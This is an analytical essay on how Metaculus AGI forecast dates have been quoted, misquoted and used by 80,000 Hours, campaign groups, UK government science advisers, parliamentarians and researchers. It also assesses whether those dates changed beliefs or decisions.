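In March 2025, 80,000 Hours published a review of when five groups expected AGI: leaders of AI companies, AI researchers, Metaculus users, the XPT superforecasters, and Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record that had studied AI more closely than the superforecasters. The Metaculus figures, from December 2024, were a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. They were accurate enough, though if anything they put AGI slightly later than the February 2025 forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which had a lower quartile of 10 October 2026 and a median of 4 April 2030.

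Few writers who quote the date criticise it as openly as 80,000 Hours does. Its review calls the general question's definition too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. The review also calls it too lax, because a system could pass without being able to work independently for long periods or come up with new scientific ideas. Because the definition is too lax as well as too strict, readers can't assume the median is a late estimate for AI that does remote work. Such AI could arrive before the median or long after it.

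The review wrongly says that the XPT superforecasters used "the same definition as Metaculus" when they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 (2047 in the summary table). Hadshar shows that the superforecasters' definition left out robotics, so readers who believed the definitions matched would underestimate how much the superforecasters and Metaculus forecasters disagreed.

80,000 Hours tells readers to discount the superforecasters somewhat, since they forecast before ChatGPT, lacked expertise in AI, and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power for training. It finds weaknesses in the other groups too. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is "a realistic possibility", that many people expect it much later, and that expert opinion can neither rule it in nor out. The Metaculus forecast supports this modest conclusion, since a 25% chance by 2027 is enough for a realistic possibility,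 and so is the 25% chance by 2029 in the February 2026 update.

The author says he prefers to work out the date "bottom up", from the causes of AI progress, as he does in a longer article. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader objected that the median superforecaster in one survey gave even odds of AGI only by 2081. The author replied by pointing to the review of expert views and playing down how much weight such views deserve. If he does give them little weight, a change in the Metaculus date in either direction should barely affect his case.

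### Forecasts keep shortening, so expect it sooner still

In the review's best-known sentence, a graph caption, 80,000 Hours wrote that in four years the "mean estimate" on Metaculus had "plummeted from 50 years to five years", and added that the definition had problems. In the main text, it put the median at "50 years away as recently as 2020".

The five-year figure matches the median, which was 5.1 years away in February 2025, but the fifty-year figure is much harder to justify. A search in late 2026 found no archived copy of either question's page from 2020, though other people recorded the dates or downloaded the data.

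| Time | Question | Median | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Weak | 2050 | 30 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | Weak | 2032 | 12 | *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction* |
| August 2020 | General | about 2054 | 33 | Straight line fitted on LessWrong |
| October 2021 | Weak | 2047 | 26 | *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction* |
| March 2022 | General | 2058 | 36 | Our World in Data |

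None of the five figures is close to 50 years. The August 2020 figure for the general question is an estimate, made by extending the LessWrong commenter's straight line back to the day the question opened. The true figure was probably somewhat earlier, because the median rose through 2021 before it fell, and a straight line through points that rise and then fall starts too high. The other figures come from people who reported the median itself, including a commenter on *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*, a forum post from spring 2022.

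The caption's word "mean" does not explain the gap. The general question's forecast has a long tail of late dates, so its mean may well have been 50 years away in 2020. But the mean was not five years away in early 2025, because the 1.7% of probability beyond 2199 alone would have pushed it to about eight years. One end of the comparison is wrong whichever statistic the author meant.

The 50 may come from a chart like ARK Invest's, with its partly unexplained early values.

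The general median still moved about 24 years earlier, from about 2054 in August 2020 to April 2030 in February 2025. The published claim, if read as a move from 2070 to 2030, implies a shift of 40 years.

#### How the claim spread

Other writers repeated the numbers without the reservations. Longterm Wiki quotes the caption's sentence about 50 years and five years but leaves out the next sentence, which is about the definition. Its table of Metaculus medians lists 2040 for 2023, although the general median was already about 2033 in March 2023.

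TechBullion, a business and technology site, converted the years into dates and reported "a shift from 2070 to 2033 in less than six years", which it called one of the fastest revaluations of a major technological forecast in modern history. Nobody seems to have recorded a Metaculus median of 2070. The site got that date by adding 50 to 2020, which made a loose phrase look precise. Measured from about 2054 instead, the shift is about 21 years rather than 37.

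TechBullion's passage also omits the reversal. It includes the fall since 2020 but not the next sentence in 80,000 Hours' 2026 update, which says that the 25% and 50% dates had each moved two years later over the past year. The update itself still opens with the old graph and the statement that every group shortened its estimates in recent years.

#### Does a fall predict a further fall?

People who argue that AGI will come sooner than forecast because forecasts have shortened are assuming that forecasters are still reacting too slowly. Whether forecasts have shortened also depends on where the comparison starts. The weak question's median was 2032 in August 2020, rose to 2047, and had fallen back to November 2032 by the afternoon of 19 April 2022. Someone comparing only August 2020 with that afternoon would have found no shortening.

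People who followed the forecasts closely struggled to explain these swings. The commenter who recorded them wondered whether the date had moved later because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, and earlier because people saw Google's PaLM as its equal. On *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, another commenter saw the general median turn sharply around December 2021 but couldn't name a cause, since the major models of that period came out in 2022. A third suggested early work on chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If informed readers can't explain the turn even afterwards, they are unlikely to predict when the median will turn next.

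There is better evidence that AI researchers react slowly. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022 they expected AI to start writing simple Python code around 2027. A year later they said 2025, and AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. Between the same two surveys, their date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. This is a reason to expect more progress to come sooner than forecast, but Metaculus users are a different group and had already made their biggest revision in 2022.

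Lab leaders' dates have sometimes stayed just as far away as time passed. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had described something like AGI as two to three years away and was still saying two to three years 20 months later. His predicted date had moved later by 20 months, even though the number of years remaining had not changed.

### Even neutral forecasters agree with the labs

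People use this argument to counter the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate to attract investors. It works only if the forecasters' date is close to the companies', both groups mean the same thing by AGI, and the forecasters reached their date independently.

In early 2025, company leaders were saying AGI was two to five years away, and Metaculus's general median in February was close to that, at just over five years. By June the median had moved to July 2033, about eight years away. A campaigner could therefore have cited Metaculus in support of the labs in February, and a sceptic could have cited it against them four months later. The median on 6 December 2026 was April 2030, which would fall within a range of two to five years.

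AI company leaders seldom define AGI, so it is hard to tell whether they and Metaculus forecasters mean the same thing. 80,000 Hours lists "unclear definition" in the leaders' row of its summary table. The leaders are unlikely to have in mind Metaculus's requirement that the system be able to assemble a model Ferrari.

#### The independence objection

Sceptics reply that Metaculus forecasters and AI safety advocates belong to much the same community, so their agreement is weak evidence. Even 80,000 Hours, which is sympathetic to early dates, says Metaculus users seem to be "unusually into AI". Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a good deal of work on AI risk, also gave Metaculus $5.5 million in 2022.

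The post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of* describes how a shared community could distort the dates. People are more likely to repeat a guess that AGI will arrive shockingly soon than one that it will arrive sometime in the 2100s, because the earlier date is more interesting. Someone who gets forecasts from friends and social media feeds will therefore hear a biased sample. If that person then enters a forecast on Metaculus, the bias goes into the median, which people then repeat.

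Forecasters also see what the labs predict. In October 2025 the page for the weak question displayed news stories beneath the forecast, including one headed "Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028". A forecaster who moves to an earlier date after reading that is partly repeating OpenAI's view, so quoting the median to confirm that view would count the same evidence twice.

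Having many forecasters doesn't fix this if their errors are correlated. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size, and the average correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their plain average is about as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With 1,900 forecasters, that is about ten independent forecasts if *r* is 0.1 and two if *r* is 0.5. Nobody knows the real correlation for AGI forecasts, but even a low one would mean that most of the crowd adds almost nothing to the average's accuracy.

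#### The answer to it

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that interest in AI brings knowledge as well as bias. Samotsvety's forecasters had engaged with AI much more than the XPT superforecasters, and in 2023 they gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The superforecasters had put the chance below 25% for any date before the late 2040s. Sceptics and defenders will disagree about whether enthusiasm or expertise explains the difference, but part of it is timing, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety had also given later dates in 2022. Todd's comparison of forecasts with recent progress favours the defenders, since the superforecasters had underestimated that progress more than the AI experts had.

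A more direct way to answer the objection is to ask people whom Metaculus didn't recruit. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. So the superforecasters expect rapid progress on software, and sooner than the experts do.

The same panel still put AGI around 2050, if it arrives this century. The XPT superforecasters' median date for a list of tests was even later, although Hadshar gives it a 90% confidence interval from 2035 to 2120. Different definitions explain some of the difference from Metaculus, but these are the most neutral forecasters available and they have not endorsed the labs' dates. They do support the weaker claim that AI is likely to become very capable at software within a few years. A campaigner who wants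 independent support would do better to quote them on software than to quote Metaculus on AGI.

### Campaign groups and Anthony Aguirre's two roles

*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an outreach page about AI risk, has one of the better short citations, although its title attributes all the forecasts to experts. It gives Metaculus medians of 2033 for "the first general AI system" and 2027 for "weakly general AI", both as of July 2025, and these match the captures from that summer. The page also lists three researchers' medians from a 2023 discussion (2027, 2036 and 2073), so readers can see how far informed people disagree.

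The Future of Life Institute is a more delicate case because Anthony Aguirre co-founded both the Institute and Metaculus. The Institute's staff page, *Anthony Aguirre*, lists him as its president and chief executive and as "a creator" of Metaculus. Two other profiles, *Anthony Aguirre* on the OECD's AI site and Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre*, describe him as president of Metaculus, but both are undated and he may no longer hold that post. He does not run the site day to day. Turan joined Metaculus as chief executive in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

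The Institute campaigns for a pause in AI development and mandatory licences for the most advanced systems. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and in February 2025 Anthony Aguirre told Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that it still wanted one. The head of an organisation that wants AGI development to stop therefore helped to create the site whose AGI dates campaigners quote as neutral. He probably also wrote the weak question, whose author is listed as Anthony, with no surname.

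Two searches in late 2026 found nobody who had criticised this overlap in print or defended it against criticism. The overlap was never a secret, and the Future of Life Institute introduced Aguirre as a founder of both organisations in *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). He told Filan that he had started Metaculus at the same time as the Institute "for a reason", because steering the future requires some idea of what might happen. He meant it to serve the Institute and anyone else who plans ahead.

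Aguirre could hardly set the date himself, because the site's weighting formula gives the newest of 1,900 forecasts only about 1% of the total weight. In the months after he used Filan's podcast to call for a pause, the general median also shifted to a date about three years later, which weakened the case for urgency. A founder has more influence over how questions are worded and who hears about the site. If many early users came through circles already worried about AI, the forecast could lean towards early dates without anyone interfering. This is the same objection about independence, and having a separate chief executive doesn't answer it.

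The Institute may not need the dates much. Aguirre told Filan that Metaculus had been "surprisingly" little use to it, and that turning a vague worry into a precise question had been more useful than the resulting probabilities. He made an exception for AGI, saying that whether the Metaculus date is 2030 or 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what people in AI safety think about. Yet he gave no date when he argued for a pause in the same interview. He said that companies were racing without oversight and that nobody knew whether people could control a superintelligence. As an analogy, he said that ten kindergartners who bring in a corporate chief executive to solve their problems will not control the executive.

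That argument would be no stronger or weaker if the median were 2050. The Future of Life Institute does open with timing in *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, an episode about Aguirre's 2025 essay. It says AI companies are working toward AGI and are likely to succeed "possibly within years". It bases this on what the companies are trying to do and cites no forecast there.

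## How governments and parliaments have used the dates

Searches in late 2026 found one government paper that cites a Metaculus AGI question, in a footnote that omits the forecast date. Elsewhere, politicians and witnesses took dates from AI executives, unnamed experts or "prediction markets". The searches were most thorough for the UK. They covered few US or Australian records and none from the EU or Canada, so officials there may have cited Metaculus too.

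A wrong date does little harm in a background paragraph. It can sway a vote if it is cited as a reason for urgency, and it can commit a department to years of spending if it is used as a planning assumption.

### A footnote in a UK government paper

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* in 2023, shortly before the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit. "Frontier AI" is the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. GO-Science labelled the paper "Not a statement of government policy".

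GO-Science wrote in paragraph 33 that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2068, but that "prediction platforms expect AGI much sooner". Footnote 48, the source for the quoted claim, cites a single page from one platform, Metaculus, as accessed in October 2023. That page is for the weak question, the easier of Metaculus' two AGI questions.

The claim would still hold with the general question. In 2023 the weak question's median was around 2026 and the general question's was around 2032, both earlier than 2040, the earliest survey date. But using the general question shrinks the gap from about 14 years to about eight, and some of the remaining gap comes from differing definitions. GO-Science had warned in paragraph 21 that surveys are hard to compare with each other because their questions and definitions differ, but it then compared them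 with a forecast whose definition differed even more.

The footnote contains no figure, so nothing in it can go out of date. Readers can use the month of access to work out which archived copy of the page to look for.

In paragraph 20, GO-Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise and often predicts technological progress too early or too late. Both criticisms could apply to Metaculus. GO-Science also objected that forecasts may leave out factors such as regulation and public acceptance. That is a fair criticism of models that extrapolate from computing power, as two of the three AI forecasts cited there do, but it is less fair to Metaculus, whose users can allow for regulation in their forecasts.

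The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for a first AGI ranging "from 2025 to 2070 to never". GO-Science did not claim they were a representative sample and gave the range only to show how uncertain experts were. The range excludes almost nothing, and a minister can't learn from it how likely the early dates are. The Metaculus forecast includes a probability for each year, but GO-Science reported only its rough direction, "much sooner".

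The date takes up half a sentence of the paper and serves only as background. Three paragraphs later, GO-Science wrote that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because a model can be dangerous without matching human abilities in every area.

### Scenarios instead of dates

GO-Science has since turned to scenarios, which describe several possible futures in detail. The first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), draws on the same evidence as the 2023 paper, but its chapter on AI capability does not cite Metaculus. GO-Science cited a Wired article for the debate over how close AGI is. GO-Science treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030, that departments could use to test their plans.

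GO-Science finished that report in January 2024 but didn't publish it until April 2025. By February 2025 the median on Metaculus' general question had moved by about two years, so a Metaculus date in the report would probably have been outdated on publication.

The second set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has no Metaculus page in its reference list. GO-Science wrote that AGI could arrive before 2030 or significantly later, and it advised policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the threshold. AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, continues at its current rate in two, and takes off in the fifth. The glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks, and by that definition AGI exists by 2030 in three of the five scenarios. GO-Science chose the scenarios to be varied and challenging and explicitly did not estimate how likely each one is,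 so three out of five does not mean a 60% chance.

GO-Science relied partly on measurements to show how fast AI is improving. It cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with about a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months, though elsewhere in the report GO-Science gives the doubling time as about seven months. Such measurements are easier to check than a forecast, but using them to date AGI requires a judgement about how far progress in software carries over to other work. GO-Science acknowledged that they don't measure performance on messier tasks.

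GO-Science also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts from 30 countries, on what AI can already do. A reader would have to check the reference lists of the Safety Reports to learn whether they cite Metaculus, since GO-Science's citation doesn't show this.

#### Should officials use probabilities at all?

GO-Science argued that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved "by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It has a point about AGI, because the general median moved 39 months further into the future in the first half of 2025, and any plan that depended on it would have needed rewriting. Forecasters would still disagree with GO-Science, since much of their work is putting probabilities on events that have never happened.

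When scenarios have no probabilities, a department still has to decide how much to spend on each one, so it ends up choosing weights without stating them. The Department of Health and Social Care did something like this when it adapted the scenarios, according to a case study in the 2026 report. It assumed high AI capability as a baseline and worked with the three scenarios that include it. In June 2026, by contrast, Metaculus users gave less than even odds that a system would pass the general question's tests by 2030.

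The department may still have chosen sensibly. It defined advanced AI differently, and it wanted to know how the health service would use such AI, not whether it would exist. But it left out both scenarios in which progress slows, so the exercise can't show which plans would waste money if AI turns out less capable than expected. The department's choice is the clearest case of a planning assumption in these documents, and it did not come from a forecast.

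### "Prediction markets" before a UK committee

On 17 December 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, questioned two professors from American universities: Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, and Ethan Mollick, who studies the effects of AI on work and education. According to the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Lord Murray asked what they expected over the next ten years and how certain they were.

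Yampolskiy called prediction markets "the best tool that we have for predicting the future". He said they predicted human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, depending on the definition. By human-level, he meant able to do any useful work expected of an online employee. He thought a 90% chance was reasonable. He recommended measures such as regulation and bans on developing general superintelligence, and said they should come as soon as possible "given what prediction markets are telling us".

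He didn't name a market, so the committee couldn't tell from his answer which forecasts he meant. He may have meant the two AGI questions on Metaculus, which people often call a market. But that winter the median was in late 2027 for the weak AGI question and in 2033 for the general one, and only the earlier year in his range fits. His range fits the medians from a year earlier much better (December 2026 and April 2030), so he could have been remembering old figures. He could also have meant a real market, such as Kalshi.

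The 90% did not come from Metaculus. It is unclear whether Yampolskiy meant 90% by 2030 or within the ten years Lord Murray had asked about, but the Metaculus forecast was far lower either way. If the probability between the published dates is spread evenly, the October 2025 forecast on the general question gave about a 37% chance by the end of 2030 and about 55% by December 2035. Yampolskiy was entitled to be more confident than the crowd, but he gave the 90% shortly after praising prediction markets, so his listeners could easily have thought the figure came from them.

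Mollick replied with an example of forecasters badly underestimating AI. In a 2022 tournament associated with Philip Tetlock, apparently the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people in the field gave 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in 2025. Mollick concluded that the committee should plan with scenarios "rather than picking certainties".

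One surprise doesn't show that the forecasters were bad, since things with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, but it fits Todd's finding that superforecasters have generally underestimated AI. Mollick's example therefore weakens Yampolskiy's claim that prediction markets are the best tool, but not his case for urgency, because the result came earlier than the forecasters expected.

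### Three dates in one Lords debate

Seven weeks later, Baroness Berger asked the government in the House of Lords when it expected superintelligence. Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records, has the full exchange. Speakers gave three different dates within a few minutes and cited no source for any of them.

The minister, Lord Leong, answered that "some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. That is almost certain to be true, since only a handful of experts need to think so. Baroness Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", and asked when the government would regulate. Lord Leong didn't correct her, although she had turned some experts' view of what could happen into a general expectation and shortened a period of up to almost five years to a couple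 of years.

Lord Ranger then said that "most experts predict" AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He used those dates to play down the urgency and turned to how small British AI firms could win government contracts. He declared an interest as co-founder of an alliance of such firms.

Lord Ranger's claim is hard to support from any of the surveys discussed so far. The median in the autumn 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, close to his range, but a median doesn't show that most experts predict a date near it. The researchers' answers ranged from 2030 or earlier to after 2100, so it is very unlikely that most fell within any five-year period. He also called AGI "the singularity", a term the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised along with the date 2045, so the end of Lord Ranger's range may have come from Kurzweil.

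Lord Tarassenko made a better case for urgency without giving a date. He cited a source anyone could look up, that day's International AI Safety Report, for the finding that AI was improving faster than anticipated, and asked the minister to set up a working group.

On the day Yampolskiy gave evidence, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, was more cautious in a written answer. Asked about the risks of superintelligence, she pointed to "considerable debate and uncertainty", according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

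### The United States and Australia

Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI* reports that in 2023 Representative Ro Khanna told a US House Armed Services subcommittee that Musk had told its chairman AGI was "five to six years away". Khanna was surprised and asked the three witnesses for their own views, and all three expected it to take longer. This is a good way for a politician to use a date, because he named its source and invited people to challenge it.

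Other appeals for urgency did not rely on Metaculus dates. At a House hearing in June 2025, according to a transcript from the US Congress (2025), Representative Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its rogue army as a form of AGI. He warned that China was making "an all-out push" to dominate the technology.

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, told US senators that a growing number of AI researchers thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade, and possibly within a few years. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, so this was a campaigner's submission, not a Senate finding. Metaculus's median date for general AI was then about eight years away, which would have supported his "within a decade". He may have cited researchers instead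 because he thought senators would give them more weight.

The Australian Senate set up an inquiry into AI in March 2024. In its reply, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity and the internet, calling it a general-purpose technology that can reshape public services and business. Jay, a software engineer who had written to the inquiry, complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government was ignoring the most important risks and moving far too slowly. Jay mentioned finishing in the top 2% of a recent forecasting competition, which is relevant experience but, like Metaculus's own record, little evidence of accuracy in forecasting AGI.

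A letter on the same blog, *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, warns that AI could kill everyone "before you campaign for re-election in 2031". The year comes from the senators' election schedule. It makes the danger vivid, but a reader could mistake it for a forecast.

The table lists the main dates next to the nearest Metaculus readings. Only the years are comparable, because the speakers meant different things by AGI and Lord Leong was talking about superintelligence.

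| Who gave the date | Date | Source named | Metaculus medians then (weak; general) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, October 2023 | "Much sooner" than 2040–2068 | Metaculus, weak question | About 2026; about 2032 | Background |
| Khanna, 2023 | Five to six years away | Elon Musk | January 2026; October 2031 | Question to witnesses |
| Bourgon, December 2023 | Within a decade, possibly a few years | AI researchers | About 2026; about 2032 | Urgency |
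| Yampolskiy, December 2025 | 2027 to 2030 | "Prediction markets" | Late 2027; 2033 | Urgency |
| Lord Leong, February 2026 | Possibly by 2030 | "Some experts" | November 2027; April 2033 | Background |
| Lord Ranger, February 2026 | 2040 to 2045, if at all | "Most experts" | November 2027; April 2033 | Reason to focus on other matters |

### What a briefing needs beyond a median

Governments are slow, so the chance of early arrival usually matters more to them than the median. The Australian inquiry took just over two years from its creation to the government's response. If another government had set up a similar inquiry in late October 2026 and taken as long, it would have responded in early November 2028. In the latest full reading, the forecast for the general question was 25% by March 2028 and 50% by November 2030, so the chance of a system passing the question's tests before that response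 was about 31%. For the weak question, where Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027, the same calculation gives about 63%.

The choice of question would even change the wording of the briefing. GO-Science's 2023 paper includes a scale that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words. On that scale, 25–35% is "unlikely" and 55–75% is "likely or probable". An official could therefore cite Metaculus accurately and tell a minister either that AGI was unlikely to arrive before the inquiry ended or that it was likely to.

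Preparing for AGI can be worthwhile even when its early arrival is "unlikely", because the decision depends on the costs as well as the probability. Suppose preparing now costs *C*, being caught unprepared would mean a loss of *D*, and *p* is the chance that AGI arrives before a later start would be ready. If preparing now would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing when *p* is greater than *C*/*D*. If the loss would be ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%, and 31% is well above that. The calculation doesn't use the median. Real decisions are more complicated, because preparation may only partly work and waiting may bring better information, but they still depend on the probability of AGI by a particular deadline.

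For some decisions, the late end of the forecast matters more. A health department that trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to replace them would need to know the chance that AI still couldn't do the job in ten years. In the October 2026 forecast, the chance that AI would still not have passed the general question's tests in ten years was one in four.

The definition also has to match the decision. The health department needs to know when AI can read scans safely, and knowing when a robot can build a model car is almost no help with that. AI might also matter to a department long before it counts as AGI. Hadshar notes that AI could transform the world by complementing people at some tasks, without outperforming them at everything.

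GO-Science left UK government action out of its scenarios so that departments could add a policy and see what changed. A Metaculus date is harder to use this way because forecasters take government action into account. If they expect governments to slow AI down, their median already includes some delay, and a department that added the delay from its own planned law would count part of the effect twice.

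Custom forecasts could solve some of these problems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and public sites like Metaculus cover only a small number of questions. A government department could now ask an AI system for a forecast based on the department's own definition and deadline. But nobody yet knows how well these systems do on less ordinary questions, such as when AGI will arrive.

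Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things that still need testing. These are forecasts of what will happen if something else happens first, which is close to what a minister considering a law wants to know. But even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose forecasters thought AGI by 2030 more likely if Parliament passed a strict AI law in 2027. The reason might be that Parliament is more likely to pass such a law if AI is already advancing quickly, rather than that the law would speed AI up.

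## Judging whether the dates changed beliefs or decisions

People who call the Metaculus dates influential can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: many people have seen the dates, writers repeat them, readers believe them, or someone made a different decision because of them.

| Claim | What would show it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People have seen the date | Page-view counts, or a poll that asks | The number of forecasters |
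| Writers repeat it | A quotation that matches a reading of one of the questions | The same year with no source |
| Readers believe it | The same people's forecasts before and after they see it, with a comparison group | Quoting it with approval |
| Someone acted on it | A record that gives the date as a reason for a decision | A decision soon after the date moved |

Searches in late 2026 found no page-view figures for either question. The audience must be larger than the roughly 1,900 people who have forecast on the general question, since the Our World in Data chart alone has shown readers the 2040 date for years. It is not known how many of those readers noticed the date.

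Repetition is much easier to show than a change in beliefs or decisions. In April 2026, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The paper gave the Metaculus median as about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The 2033 date fits the general question. The 2070 date is the same unsupported one that TechBullion gave, and it probably has the same origin, since the paper cites the 80,000 Hours review in the same paragraph.

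Large language models drafted most of the RAND text, and each of its four authors then checked every reference. That kind of check can confirm that a number appears in the source, but it won't catch an error in the source itself.

### Did anyone change their mind?

The searches found nobody who wrote that a Metaculus median had changed their AGI date. The closest case is the reader in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* who used the dates to question career advice, which suggests the reader believed them at least somewhat. The Lifeboat Foundation blogger who reposted the January 2026 date stayed in "the 2029 camp".

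*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026*, a LessWrong post, charts how named forecasters have revised their dates. Its author writes that the chart gives intuitions about how people may update soon, and takes that as a reason to update now. This is clearer evidence that some readers learn from forecasts, but this author was learning from individual forecasters rather than from Metaculus.

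Self-reports would be weak evidence anyway, because someone who moves to an earlier date after trying a new AI model and then reading Metaculus may not know which of the two changed their mind. An experiment can separate the two effects, and one existing experiment comes close to doing so.

### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income.

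The abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports mostly null results. Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for the policies. Menon and Zhang found more concern about unemployment in the three groups given dates, taken together, than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences. Hearing about the threat seems to have affected concern more than the specific date did.

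UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article about the study, reports that 2060 was the only single date that significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result. That result doesn't show that distant dates worry people more than near ones, because one effect can be statistically significant and another narrowly miss significance without any reliable difference between the two.

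The experiment could easily have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points but would usually miss a difference of two or three.

The early dates may also have matched what people already believed. In a US survey reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median forecast for AGI was only two years away. A participant who already believed that would have learned nothing from a forecast of "2026". The same survey found 63% support for a ban on AI smarter than humans, so many people wanted strict rules without any prompting about dates.

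Menon and Zhang attributed their dates to experts and did not test how credible people found such forecasts. A date from a forecasting website might have a larger or smaller effect. Officials and donors might also react differently from the general public, since they can do something about the problem. Still, anyone who claims that a Metaculus date will lead the public to demand regulation has to explain why it would work when "experts predict 2026" did not. The searches found no experiment that used the Metaculus dates themselves.

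### Grants, campaigns and official decisions

The searches found no funder or government that gave a Metaculus AGI median as its reason for a grant, a law or a budget. The one UK government footnote appears in a background paragraph. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million, which shows that it wanted the forecasts to exist, not that it used them to decide which grants to make.

The closest example of the Metaculus date influencing a decision is an Effective Altruism Forum post about an organisation's strategy, which cited the fall in the date. A commenter objected that the question was a poor measure of AGI. The writer agreed and explained that the date was included mainly to show how far the organisation and others had already revised their expectations, so by this account it did not cause the revision.

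Alexander thinks it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously but easy to convince effective altruists, who do much of the work on AI safety. He was writing about what automated forecasts could do for AI policy and grantmaking. If he is right, though, effects of the Metaculus dates are more likely to appear in the internal documents of AI safety funders than in parliamentary records, and outsiders can't read most of those documents.

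Officials may have a good reason to ignore forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that decisionmakers have underused them partly because knowing that something has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show whether a particular policy would change that chance. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post by a campaigner for pausing AI, argues that most updates to timelines "simply are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention". The post makes an exception for policies that depend more on timing than a pause does.

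RAND also describes a stronger kind of influence, in which a forecast helps bring about what it predicts. Its example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. Chip makers came to treat the trend as a target because any company that fell behind it expected to lose ground to competitors, and the industry built its planning documents around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A Metaculus date could also help fulfil itself if it drew money and talent into AI. That would require an investor or laboratory to plan around the date, and the searches found none that did.

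### Research that uses the forecast, and research that doesn't

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses the general question's forecast in a model of how households save if they expect AI to transform the economy. In the baseline version, richer households will control proportionally more AI labour, which gives everyone a reason to build up wealth beforehand. The model needs a probability of transformative AI for each year, and the paper bases these probabilities on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and Metaculus question 5121.

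A different Metaculus curve would therefore change what the model's households expect, so the forecast has real influence here. But the paper makes two mistakes about its source. It treats a forecast about four tests, one of which involves a model car, as a forecast of AI that transforms the economy. It also calls Metaculus "reputation-weighted", which describes the discontinued Metaculus Prediction, not the community prediction.

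Readers can measure how much Metaculus influenced Epoch AI's combined forecast. Epoch staff rated how much they trusted each of five judgement-based forecasts, and combined the forecasts using those ratings as weights. They gave a weight of 0.23 to Metaculus, whose forecast on 11 October 2022 put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 63%.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2022 | 40% | 0.08 |
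| Metaculus, general question | 63% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 |
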